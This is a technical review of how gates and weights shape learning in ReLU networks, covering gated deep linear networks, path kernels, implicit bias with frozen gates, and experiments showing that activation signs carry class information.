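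The flips follow the predicted square-root law closely. The kernel changes less than the bound allows, partly because flips in opposite directions cancel. In this small task, a width of a few thousand, far below what the general theorems require, was enough for the fixed-gate model to be accurate to about 2%. At a width of 256, the flips made a clear difference.

Gate stability also depends on how training starts. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies regression with very high-dimensional inputs. It gives conditions under which, if every gate is on at the start, the first step turns off the gates of examples with negative labels, while those of examples with positive labels stay on. In simulations, this pattern broke down with random starting weights, with lower-dimensional inputs, and with several units whose output weights had the same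 sign.

The closest evidence for ordinary training of deep networks comes from Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*. They trained 18 combinations of model and dataset, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and Transformers with ReLUs in their feedforward blocks. After every batch they recorded the average weight change and the share of gates that had flipped on a fixed set of validation examples. They then rescaled each curve to its own range and compared the averages. By this measure, gates settled earlier than weights in 17 of the 18 cases, with an average ratio of 3.85. Four Transformers with ratios between 7.2 and 12 raise that average considerably, and the median is about 2.7. The ratio was only 1.05 to 1.23 for three of the four fully connected networks, and 0.71 for the fourth, trained on MNIST, where the gates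 settled later than the weights.

These figures compare each batch with the one before, not with the start of training. A network could change much of its activation pattern in the first few epochs and still have a low flip rate afterwards, and even a low rate can add up to a large change over thousands of batches. The measurements therefore support treating gates as fairly settled late in training, but they do not show that gates stay near their initial states, as the convergence proofs require.

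Nearly fixed gates make convergence easier to prove, but training can converge even when gates keep flipping in its late stages. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) reports this for a two-layer network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Each flip changed the effective features for the same image, yet the loss still converged at about the rate that the paper's theory predicts.

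## Theories of learning with the gates held fixed

In a very wide network, few gates flip because the weights barely move. Other theories assume that the gates stay fixed however far the weights move during training. The theorist chooses in advance which gates are on for each training example. Such a network can learn new features, which a kernel method cannot, and its learning equations are often simple enough to solve. The drawback is that the theory does not determine which gates are on.

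### Deep linear networks that share weights

In a network without biases, deleting the units whose gates are off for a training example leaves a deep linear network. Training examples with the same activation pattern use the same linear network, while those with different patterns share only the units that are on for both. In the worked example, the first and third units are on for (2, 1), but only the third is on for (2, 3). With these gates frozen, training on (2, 3) leaves the first unit's weights unchanged but changes the third's, which also changes the output at (2, 1).

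Freezing the gates removes the bends from the loss, which for squared error becomes a polynomial in the weights. Learning is still nonlinear, because the output depends on products of weights. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, review the standard solution for deep linear networks, which dates from 2014. The simplest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so the output is the input times two weights. If both weights start at the same small positive value, their product w follows

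τ dw/dt = 2w (λ - δw)

Here λ is the average of input times target over the training examples, δ is the average squared input, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve. At first w hardly grows, because the gradient for each weight contains the other weight and both are small. Growth then speeds up, and w levels off at λ/δ, the least-squares answer. The time this takes is proportional to 1/λ and depends only logarithmically on the starting value.

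A larger linear network behaves like many of these small ones side by side, one for each singular value of the input-output correlation matrix (the average of y x^T). This requires that the average of x x^T has the same input-side singular vectors, and that the weight matrices line up with those vectors. Each singular value of the network's overall matrix then follows its own copy of the equation, with λ equal to the matching singular value of the correlation matrix. The network learns the strongest correlations first, and the loss falls in steps. When training starts from small weights, the weight matrices tend to line up early, but the theory assumes this alignment rather than deriving it.

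### Pathways and the equations for their learning

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) extended this solution to networks with gates. In their gated deep linear network, every unit is linear, and gates switch on or off whole groups of units or the connections between groups. A pathway is a route from input to output through these groups. The dataset includes the gate settings for each example, along with its input and target.

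Let g_p be 1 when every gate on pathway p is on and 0 otherwise. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the gates affect learning only through the average over the data of g_p y x^T for each pathway and of g_j g_p x x^T for each pair of pathways. Each pathway therefore learns as a deep linear network would from the examples that switch it on, and pathways that are on for the same example jointly reduce its error.

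A small task shows the effect of the gates. The input is two random numbers between -1 and 1, and a context determines which one the network should output. With one pathway that is always on, the network learns the weights (1/2, 1/2), which is the best a linear function can do. With one pathway for each context, the two pathways learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), which solves the task exactly.

If all the correlation matrices share their singular vectors and the weights start in line with them, the learning equations separate as before. For the weights e between two groups, with singular values B_e,

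τ dB_e/dt = the sum, over pathways p through e, of B_{p\e} [S(p) - the sum, over pathways j with the same output as p, of B_j D(j,p)]

S(p) contains the singular values of the input-output correlation for pathway p, and D(j,p) contains the input correlations that pathways j and p share. B_j is the product of the singular values along pathway j, and B_{p\e} is the product along p with e left out. The bracket is the part of the target that the network has not learned yet. Weights therefore learn faster when their pathways have strong input-output correlations and when many pathways run through them.

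### A worked case: exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) task has four inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The target is 1 at two opposite corners and -1 at the other two, so the best linear function outputs 0 everywhere. Saxe and colleagues used four pathways, each on at exactly one corner. A ReLU unit whose weights point towards (1, 1) can implement such a gate, because its pre-activation is positive at that corner, negative at the opposite one and zero at the other two.

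For the pathway that is on at (1, 1), with target 1, the average of g y x over the four examples is (1/4, 1/4). Its singular value is the length of this vector, s = √2/4, or about 0.35. The average squared input along the same direction is d = 1/2. The strength a of the pathway, which is the singular value of its overall matrix, follows the S-shaped curve

τ da/dt = 2a (s - da)

and levels off at s/d, or about 0.71. The input (1, 1) has length √2, so the output there is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, as it should be. The other pathways behave identically, and the total loss is (a - 1/√2)².

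Suppose a starts at 0.001. After about 6τ it has reached a tenth of its final value, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.405. After another 6τ it has reached nine tenths, and the loss is 0.005. Saxe and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden units ten times from small random weights, and the loss closely followed this kind of curve. The trained hidden units fell into four types that matched the four pathways.

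### The race

A task usually allows several gatings, and the network learns faster with some than with others. Saxe and colleagues studied this with a routing task, in which a network receives input from one of M sources and must send the answer to one of M destinations. The correct mapping is the same for all M² combinations. The gatings range from a separate hidden pathway for each combination to a single hidden pathway shared by all of them, where gates select only the source and the destination.

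When P combinations share a hidden pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate that includes a factor of P/M². With M = 10, this factor is 0.01 for a separate pathway (P = 1) and 1 for a fully shared one (P = 100). A network with both kinds of pathway therefore reduces most of its error through the shared one before the separate ones have grown much, which is why the theory is called the "neural race".

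The shared pathway also generalises better because it maps inputs from all sources to the same internal representation, so the network can handle combinations of source and destination that were absent from training. In simulations with M = 10, this happened reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. With fewer, the shared pathway's speed advantage was too small. The result also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the training combinations equally well but failed on new ones, because they stayed close to their random initial features, as in the kernel theory.

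Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with images, using MNIST digits with 10,000 combinations and CIFAR-10 with 1,600. They made the sources by rotating images or shuffling their pixels, and the destinations by permuting the labels. Accuracy on new combinations again became nearly perfect at about 40% coverage. The researchers chose the gates to suit the task, and for CIFAR-10 they first used a pretrained network to turn the images into features. The experiments therefore confirm, on realistic data, the predictions about sharing and starting weights, but they do not test whether a ReLU network would learn the same gates.

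### Finding a gated network that matches a ReLU network

Jarvis and colleagues studied which gates a ReLU network uses. They looked for a gated linear network that gives the same output as a given ReLU network throughout training, and called it a rectified linear network. Copying every gate of the ReLU network at every training step always produces such a match but explains nothing, so they looked for one with as few distinct gating patterns as possible.

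Their first test adds a third coordinate to XOR. This coordinate equals Δ for examples with target 1 and -Δ for the others, so a linear function can separate the classes whenever Δ > 0. They compare two gatings. The first has two pathways, one for each class, which learn from the third coordinate only. The second has four pathways, one for each example. The singular value that sets the learning speed is Δ/2 for the first gating and √(1/8 + Δ²/16) for the second.

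| Δ | Two pathways | Four pathways | Faster gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | four |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | four |
| 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.408 | equal |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | two |
| 2 | 1 | 0.612 | two |

The two speeds are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.816. In simulations, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed the loss curve of whichever gating was faster. For Δ between 0 and 0.816, they therefore learned a nonlinear boundary, although a linear one would have separated the classes.

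In the second, larger test, each input specifies one of eight objects and one of three contexts. The network must output properties of the object, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found that the ReLU network matched a gated network with one pathway that is always on and three more that are each on in two of the three contexts. With one hidden layer, the loss curves of the two networks and the curve predicted by the theory were almost indistinguishable. Sampled outputs and the relative positions of the hidden activations also agreed. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network. The pattern continued with four and five contexts, where each context pathway was on in all contexts but one.

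Jarvis and colleagues also offer a proof that no other gating gives the same loss curve. They show that removing an input feature or an output label from a pathway's data can only slow its learning. They argue that a hidden unit in this task must either be gated by context alone or be on for only one input. This leaves two candidates to compare by simulation.

The argument about hidden units considers two objects and two contexts. A unit's pre-activation is the sum of an object weight and a context weight, so the unit cannot be on for object 1 in context 2 and object 2 in context 1 and off for the other two combinations. The pre-activations of the first pair would have a positive sum and those of the second pair would not, yet both sums contain the same four weights. But this excludes only one pattern. With object weights of -1 and 2 and context weights of -1 and 2, a unit is off for one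 combination and on for the other three, a case the argument does not cover. The proof of uniqueness therefore has a gap, and the evidence for the gating is mainly the close agreement of the curves.

### A second hidden layer

The agreement became looser when Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer. In the ReLU network, all first-layer units stayed on for every input, so that layer acted linearly. The gating happened in the second layer, which again had one common pathway and context pathways that were each on in two of three contexts.

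Jarvis and colleagues trained the ReLU network and its gated counterpart 100 times each. Runs had hardly differed with one hidden layer, but here the loss curves varied from run to run because the weights lined up with the data's singular vectors at different times and not always completely. This violates the second condition behind the separated equations. They therefore compared the most typical run of each network. Their loss curves were close, with similar plateaus and drops, and the outputs on the plateaus matched. The spread between runs was also similar for both networks. The gated network thus describes how the two-layer ReLU network usually learns, but it does not predict when the loss will drop in a particular run.

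For the main results, the researchers found the gates by studying the task. They also tried a simple automatic method, which trains the ReLU network several times, records every 100 epochs which inputs turn each hidden unit on, and uses k-means clustering to group units with similar records. The centre of each cluster becomes a gating pattern. In the three-context task with one hidden layer, four clusters recovered the gating they had already found. With fewer clusters, some centres mixed two patterns and took values between 0 and 1. The method works best when a unit's gates stay the same throughout training.

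### Where training ends when gates stay frozen

The theories above describe learning over time, whereas Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, asked which solution a classifier approaches if training continues forever. Many weight settings classify the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to favour some of them without any explicit penalty. This tendency is called its implicit bias.

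Their theorem covers networks whose output, for fixed gates, is a homogeneous polynomial in the weights. This includes ReLU networks with frozen gates and no biases after the first layer. Labels are 1 or -1, and the loss must have an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. If the loss approaches zero and the weights converge in direction, that direction is proportional to a stationary point of the problem

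minimise the sum of all squared weights, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be the global minimum. The proof uses the fact that the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient late in training, because the loss on every other example decays exponentially faster.

In a network with one hidden layer, let ζ_k be the incoming weight row of hidden unit k times its output weight. The theorem then implies that the effective matrix from the input is the sum of ζ_k over the units that are on. If we treat the hidden activation in the worked example as the input, the three vectors ζ_k are (2, -2), (-8, 4) and (-1, -1). At (2, 1), the first and third units are on, so the effective matrix is (2, -2) + (-1, -1) = (1, -3), as before.

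The squared weights needed to produce a given ζ_k have the smallest sum when the output weight is as large as the length of the incoming row, and that sum is twice the length of ζ_k. Minimising the squared weights therefore amounts to minimising the sum of the lengths of the ζ_k. Statisticians call this penalty a group lasso, and it tends to set entire vectors to zero. Each ζ_k adds a bend to the network's decision boundary, so training with frozen gates favours a boundary with few bends.

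### Frozen gates and ordinary training on MNIST

To find out how much of this carries over to ordinary ReLU networks, Lippl and colleagues trained such networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 20, 50 or 100 units, and the training sets contained 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images. With frozen gates, minimising the sum of lengths is a convex problem, so they could solve it directly instead of training a frozen-gate network indefinitely. They solved it once with random gates and once with the gates the ReLU network had at the end of training.

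With random gates, the solution's accuracy was reasonably correlated with the ReLU network's, but the two disagreed on many validation images. Using the ReLU network's final gates instead made the solution more accurate at every width and made it agree with the network considerably more often, so learning the gates accounts for part of the network's performance. A substantial difference still remained, and it grew with width.

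Lippl and colleagues suggest two explanations. Real training stops after a finite time, and ReLU networks learn their gates and weights together, which may change the solution. They also trained gated linear networks with fixed gates, to which the theorem applies exactly. After 3,200 steps, these networks still disagreed with the predicted solution on more than 10% of validation images. Some of the disagreement for ReLU networks may therefore come from limited training time rather than from the gates.

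### Low rank and units with matching gates

In deep linear networks with one output, training on separable data drives each weight matrix towards rank one. Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*, examined how far this result extends to ReLU networks without biases. They start with a quantity defined for any two units in the same hidden layer, the inner product of their outgoing weights minus the inner product of their incoming weights. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this difference stays constant as long as the two units' gates match on every training example.

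This follows from the gradients. The rate of change of each inner product is a sum over training examples, whose terms multiply the error signal reaching one unit by the pre-activation of the other. Each term is also multiplied by the gate of the unit receiving the error in the sum for the incoming weights, and by the gate of the other unit in the sum for the outgoing weights. The two sums are equal if the gates match. A unit's gate always matches itself, so the difference between each unit's squared outgoing and squared incoming weights stays constant during training. If both are small at the start, they stay nearly equal, which is the balance that produces ζ_k with the smallest weight norm in the theorem of Lippl and colleagues.

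If a group of units stays on for all training examples and the conserved differences are zero at the start, the units' incoming and outgoing weight matrices have the same nonzero singular values. In a chain of such layers that ends in a single output, the last matrix has only one row and therefore rank one, so all the others must have rank one too. In an ordinary ReLU layer, different units are on for different examples, and Le and Jegelka prove that the conservation law then fails for the full matrices.

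Their low-rank theorem therefore applies only to fully connected linear layers at the end of a network, after any number of ReLU layers. It assumes that the signs of the weights stop changing, which is a different condition from stable gates. If the weights of these final layers grow without bound, as they do with logistic loss on separable data, each layer's weight matrix approaches rank one after rescaling. Most classifiers have only one linear layer after the last ReLU, and with a single output that layer has rank one anyway. So the theorem explains why the final layers have low rank when a network has several of them, but it doesn't explain low rank in the ReLU layers below.

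### Grokking once the gates have settled

Grokking is a delay in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. In *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) explain this delay with two processes. The classifier quickly fits the labels, and then weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, slowly simplifies the representation. They prove the rates of these processes for deep linear networks and use frozen gates to connect the results to ReLU networks.

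If no gate flips on any training example during some interval of training, each example's effective matrix and effective bias change over that interval only because the weights change. If the layers below the classifier layer also stay fixed, training the classifier layer is ordinary logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem.

The classifier layer can finish learning first because its gradient can be larger than those of the earlier layers. Take a network with a table of input embeddings E, a hidden weight matrix W and a classifier matrix U. For one example with output error e, the gradient for U has size |e| times the length of the hidden activation. The gradient for W is at most |e| times the spectral norm of U times the length of the embedded input. The bound for E contains the spectral norms of both U and W. If these norms are small and the hidden activation is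 not, U receives the largest gradient.

This is not true of every network. In the worked example, with an error of size 1, the gradient for the output weights is (1, 0, 3) up to sign and has length 3.2, while the gradient for the hidden weights has length 5. If the output weights were ten times smaller and the error had the same size, the length of the hidden-weight gradient would fall to 0.5 and the length of the output-weight gradient would not change.

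The difference in speed comes from two further assumptions. The first is that the gap between the correct logit and every other logit keeps growing at a steady rate ν. The loss then falls exponentially, and making it 100 times smaller takes only about 4.6/ν more time. The second, which Tan and colleagues make for the representation, is that the regularised loss is very flat near its limit, with the flatness described by an exponent θ between 1/2 and 1. The time needed to bring this loss within η of its limit then grows as η^(-(2θ-1)). With θ = 0.75, making the remaining excess 100 times smaller takes ten times as long.

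The slow rate thus follows from an assumption about flatness. Tan and colleagues motivate this assumption with the effect of weight decay on a product of L matrices, which is equivalent to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. If gradient descent acted directly on the product, this penalty would push small singular values down especially hard. But training adjusts the individual layers. If these are balanced, weight decay shrinks each singular value of the product in proportion to its size, so small ones get no extra push.

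Tan and colleagues trained a ReLU network to add modulo 113 with five strengths of weight decay. The stable rank, a measure of how many singular values are large, fell late in training. They present this as qualitative support, and do not claim that gates must settle or that low rank is the only cause of grokking.

Applying the theory to a real ReLU network also needs care, because the theorems about speed concern a single matrix, while frozen gates give one effective matrix per activation pattern. The reduction also covers only training examples, whereas grokking is about accuracy on new inputs, whose gates may still flip. The measurements of Pérez-Corral and colleagues make fixed gates more plausible late in training, but they do not show intervals without any flips.

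### Where the gates come from

A common objection to all of this work is that it takes the gates as given, when learning when to switch units on is a large part of what a ReLU network does. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their equations contain no mechanism for choosing gates and leave the search for the best gating to future work. Their partial answer is the race, meaning that if a large network starts with many possible gatings, the ones that learn fastest will end up producing most of the output.

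The XOR experiment of Jarvis and colleagues supports this answer, since the ReLU network followed the faster gating on both sides of the crossover. But the race can only rank gatings that someone has proposed. Using it also requires knowing which of them a ReLU network can implement, because the same weights set a unit's gate and carry its signal. Jarvis and colleagues reply that their conclusions do not depend on where the gates came from, since anyone can check the match with the ReLU network afterwards. This is a good defence of the theory as a description of a trained network, but it does not make the theory a prediction, and their clustering method needs a trained ReLU network to find any gates. They add that a match is only informative if the gating has few pathways, since many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the original units.

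Le and Jegelka avoid the problem in part by fixing the signs of the weights instead of the gates. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so a·ReLU(z) equals the sign of a times ReLU(|a|z). Applying this rule repeatedly moves the sizes of all the weights to the input side and leaves a larger, tree-shaped ReLU network whose weights are all 1 or -1. As long as no weight changes sign, this tree stays fixed even when gates flip. The method yields conservation laws and the low-rank theorem, but not the full learning curves that fixed gates make possible.

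Analysing gates and weights together is hard even for small networks. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which both layers train from random starting weights to learn a linear function. Even for this target, the loss surface contains several saddles without a direction of negative curvature. To avoid such difficulties, many earlier analyses excluded linear targets, added a preprocessing step or altered the early part of training.

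## Experiments that separate gates from weights and magnitudes

Some researchers tested how much of what a network has learned lies in its gates by keeping a trained network's gates and training new weights behind them. Others kept the weights and corrupted either the signs or the sizes of the hidden values. In these experiments, nearly all on image classifiers, the gates carried most of the information about an image's class.

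### One set of weights for the gate, another for the value

In a ReLU unit, the same weight row sets the gate and computes the value that passes through it. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, used separate weights for the gate and the value. Their gated linear unit (GaLU) outputs w·x if u·x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A small change in u almost never changes the output, so gradient descent cannot train u. They therefore drew u at random, kept it fixed and trained only w.

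Fiat and colleagues compared GaLU and ReLU units in networks with one hidden layer. Both kinds of network needed about m/d hidden units to memorise m random examples with d inputs each. When the networks were too small to memorise every example, ReLU networks did better, but a GaLU network with twice as many units did as well. The ReLU networks were slightly more accurate on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Fiat and colleagues also proved that the best GaLU network with random gates is competitive with the best ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values.

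So learned gates seem to add little. But a deeper network on harder images is a better test, because MNIST is easy and random labels leave nothing general for the gates to learn.

### Path features and path values

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated gates from weights in networks of any depth. They considered a network without biases and with one output, and defined two numbers for each path p from an input to the output:

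path feature φ_p(x) = (the input where p starts) × (the product of the gates along p)

path value v_p = the product of the weights along p

The product of the gates is 1 if every gate on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the inner product of the two lists:

f(x) = the sum, over all paths p, of φ_p(x) v_p

This follows from the path formula for the effective matrix, since multiplying each entry by its input and adding up gives the same sum.

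The worked example, again treating the hidden activation as the input, has six paths, two through each unit. The path values are (2, -2, -8, 4, -1, -1) for every input. At (2, 1), only the second gate is off, so the features are (2, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1) and their inner product with the path values gives the output, 4 - 2 - 2 - 1 = -1. At (2, 3), only the third gate is on, so the features are (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3) and the output is -5.

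In the formula, the output is linear in the path values, but training cannot set them independently. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units has about 210 billion paths but only 150,000 weights.

### The path kernel

The path kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their path features. A path contributes only if it is active for both inputs, and in a fully connected network the same number of such paths starts at every input. The kernel therefore splits into two factors:

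φ(x)·φ(x') = (x·x') × (the number of paths from any one input that are active for both x and x')

For (2, 1) and (2, 3), the first factor is 7. The second is 1 because only the third unit is on for both. Multiplying the two feature lists entry by entry and adding the products also gives 4 + 3 = 7.

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, simplified the second factor. A path passes through one unit per layer, in any combination, so the number of active paths two inputs share is the product, over the layers, of the number of units that are on for both. Small differences between patterns therefore compound with depth. If each input turns on 50 units in each of four layers, and the two inputs share 45 of the 50 in each layer, they share 0.9^4, or about 66%, of their active paths.

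The path kernel matters because it determines how a very wide network learns when its gates are fixed. Suppose that each trainable weight starts at σ or -σ with equal probability, independently of the gates, and that every path contains d weights. As the width grows, the neural tangent kernel approaches

d σ^(2(d-1)) × (path kernel)

The gradient for a single weight is a sum over the paths through that weight, and each path contributes its feature times the product of its other d - 1 weights. Multiplying the gradients for two inputs gives a term for every pair of paths. Terms from two different paths have random signs and average to zero, which leaves the terms where a path is paired with itself, whose squared weights give σ^(2(d-1)). Summing over all weights counts each path once for each of its d weights, which explains the factor d. In this limit, the gates affect learning only through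 the number of active paths that inputs share.

The theorem assumes that the gates are independent of the starting weights, which isn't true of an ordinary ReLU network. In experiments with random frozen gates, however, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found practically no difference between using independent starting weights and using the same weights that set the gates.

### Training new weights on learned gates

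Lakshminarayanan and Singh used two networks of the same shape to find out what the gates contribute in networks of ordinary width. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that receives the image and determines the gates. The weight network, whose weights always start at random, applies those gates to its own linear units and produces the output.

They compared three kinds of gates with an ordinary ReLU network. The random gates came from a frozen, untrained gating network, and the learned gates came from a frozen, trained ReLU network. For the third kind, the gating network trained together with the network that used its gates, and the gates could take values between 0 and 1 so that gradients could reach the gating network. The table gives the best test accuracy from each run, in percent, averaged over five runs.

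| Dataset and network | Optimiser | Random frozen gates | Gates trained alongside | Learned frozen gates | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD | 95.9 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adam | 96.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | SGD | 58.9 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam | 64.9 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
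| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | SGD | 67.4 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling | Adam | 67.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

In the last row, learned gates recover 95% of the difference between random gates and the ordinary network, even though all the weights used with them are new. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude from results like this that almost all the learned information is in the gates. The third row fits that conclusion less well, since learned gates recover only about half of the difference there. Random gates also reach 67% accuracy in the last row, where chance is 10%, because even untrained gates respond to the image and the weights can be trained to make good use of them.

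The same experiment helps explain why finite convolutional networks outperform their infinitely wide counterparts. The kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network of this kind scores 77.4% on CIFAR-10, above the network with random gates and below the one with learned gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh took gates from a ReLU network every 10 epochs during training and trained new weights on each set. Accuracy rose from 72% with the gates from epoch 10 to 79.4% with those from epoch 60. The gates are not learned in the infinite-width limit, so the kernel method lacks this improvement.

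### Constant inputs and shuffled layers

The weight network in these experiments still received the image as its input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced that input with a list of ones, so that image information could reach the weight network only through the gates. With gates from a pretrained network, VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, reached 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary version. The residual network ResNet-110 reached 93.9%, compared with 94.0%.

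They also applied the gates in the wrong order, for instance using the gates of layer 3 in layer 1. A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so in a fully connected network this leaves the path kernel unchanged. For two networks with four hidden layers, they tried all 23 reorderings. Average accuracy was 98.6% on MNIST, the same as without shuffling, and 79.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% in the original order. VGG-16 and ResNet-110 reached 93.5% with shuffled gates and a constant input.

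Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that these results challenge the usual view that a network builds up features layer by layer. The results show that the weight network doesn't need such features. But the gating network is an ordinary ReLU network, in which the sizes of the values in one layer help determine the gates of the next, so it may well build up features in the usual way. The experiments show that finished gates are nearly sufficient for classification, but not whether a network could find those gates without using magnitudes.

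In *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) removed the ReLUs from the gating network, so that a purely linear network computed the pre-activations that set the gates. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this design kept more than 83.5% of the accuracy of state-of-the-art networks. Gates set by a linear network are therefore enough for most of that accuracy, but the nonlinear computation behind ordinary gates also contributes.

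### Reading the class from the gates

A simpler test is to classify images from the gates alone, without changing the network. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded the 1,000 gates of the last hidden layer for each MNIST image. They classified test images by k-nearest neighbours, which finds the training images with the most similar gates and takes a vote among their labels. This gave 158 errors on 10,000 images, compared with 161 for the ReLU network. On CIFAR-100 they used maxout units, which pass on the largest of several values, and recorded which value was largest. Classifying from these records gave an error rate of 43.6%, compared with 34.5% for the network.

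*The Sign Code* extends the test to activation functions without gates. It splits each hidden value into a sign and a magnitude, with zero counted as negative. For a ReLU unit, the sign is positive exactly when the gate is open. SiLU and GELU shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, and tanh treats positive and negative values symmetrically. All three preserve the sign of the pre-activation.

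The main comparison covers 540 models, one for each combination of three architectures (fully connected network, ResNet-18 and vision transformer), four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts. A kNN classifier using only the signs in each model's last hidden layer closely matched the model's own accuracy for every architecture, activation function and dataset.

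These models were all fairly large. In a separate sweep over widths and depths, the signs were much less informative in shallow or narrow networks. The gap between a network's score and that of its signs generally fell below 3 percentage points once width and depth were both large enough. The boundary is not sharp. A network with ten layers of 1,024 units scored 83.0% and its signs 82.5%, but with eight layers the network scored 82.6% and its signs 78.0%.

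The result does not depend on neural collapse, a late stage of training in which each class's activations shrink towards a single point and almost any code would separate the classes. *The Sign Code* measured this in fully connected networks, where assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy, while the networks reached about 80%.

Width helps because variations in magnitude average out. Replacing each magnitude in the last hidden layer with its average for that unit and sign gives the part of each logit that depends only on the signs, and leaves a remainder. If each of d units slightly favours the predicted class over another, the sign-only margin between the two grows in proportion to d. If the remainders are nearly independent across units, their sum grows only as √d, so 100 times as many units make the ratio of the sign-only margin to the remainder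 ten times as large. Depth matters too, because with a single hidden layer the units hardly favour the right class, and width then cannot help. The ratio also stays low for tanh and residual networks, so this argument does not explain why their signs are so informative.

### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

A separate classifier may find information in a network's signs that the network itself does not use. *The Sign Code* therefore reports two tests that corrupt a trained network while it runs, using fully connected networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

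The sign test multiplies each hidden unit's output by -1 with a fixed probability. At a probability of 20%, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is near the level of random guessing, for both architectures and all four activation functions.

The magnitude test begins with a normal run that records every sign. A second run replaces the magnitudes with random numbers and restores the recorded signs at every layer. With every magnitude random, ResNet-18 kept 93–95% accuracy with all four activation functions. The fully connected networks lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and 2 with tanh.

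A flipped sign changes the next layer's pre-activations, which can change further signs and magnitudes all the way to the output. In the magnitude test, the recorded signs prevent errors from switching later gates. Suppose noise changes the hidden activation in the worked example from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5). Both signs are still positive, but the first pre-activation in the next layer falls from 1 to -0.5. Its gate would turn off in a normal run, but the magnitude test keeps it on.

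*The Sign Code* defends this asymmetry as deliberate. The magnitude test is meant to measure whether a network needs anything beyond the signs, and noise that spread freely would corrupt the signs too. That is a fair reason, but the asymmetry means the two accuracies do not measure robustness on the same scale. A fairer comparison would let both kinds of error spread, or restore the clean magnitudes at every layer after signs are flipped.

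When every magnitude is random, the last hidden layer gets its signs from the normal run and its magnitudes from a random number generator, so nothing from the earlier layers of the second run reaches the output. The test therefore shows that ResNet-18's output weights can classify from the last layer's signs alone. Those signs come from a run with correct magnitudes in every layer.

For ReLU networks, the sign test also differs from flipping gates. In the worked example, the three units output (1, 0, 3). Multiplying the third output by -1 gives (1, 0, -3), which no ReLU layer can produce, and changes the network's output from -1 to 5. Turning the third gate off gives (1, 0, 0) and a network output of 2. The test also never turns a gate on, because multiplying the second unit's zero by -1 leaves it at zero. The collapse at 20% therefore shows that a ReLU network tolerates large negative errors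 badly, but not how many actual gate flips it can tolerate.

The heavy loss in fully connected ReLU networks limits the claim that magnitudes are redundant. *The Sign Code* attributes this loss to the part of an activation function that is the same for z and -z, which the sign of z cannot capture. At z = 1 this part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh, which ranks the activations in the same order as their losses. But the value for ReLU is more than twice that for SiLU, while their losses differ by only 4 points, so the explanation is at best partial.

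The paper attributes ResNet-18's robustness to its skip connections. The two networks also differ in their training data and in their use of convolutions and batch normalisation. ResNet-18 also averages each channel over all image positions before classifying, which cancels much of the independent noise. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the skip connections.

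### Pushing same-class patterns apart

If the signs encode the class, images of the same class should have similar signs. *The Sign Code* tests this by finding the five training images whose signs are closest to a given image's and measuring the share that belong to the same class as that image. Across fully connected networks of different sizes on SVHN, this share tended to rise with test accuracy (rank correlation 0.83).

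The researchers tested whether the similarity matters by adding a penalty to the training loss for gate patterns that overlap between images of the same class. An eight-layer SiLU network still classified 97% of its training images correctly, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, and its share of same-class neighbours was only 0.34. ReLU and GELU networks also lost much of their test accuracy, while tanh networks, trained with a different version of the penalty, were partly robust.

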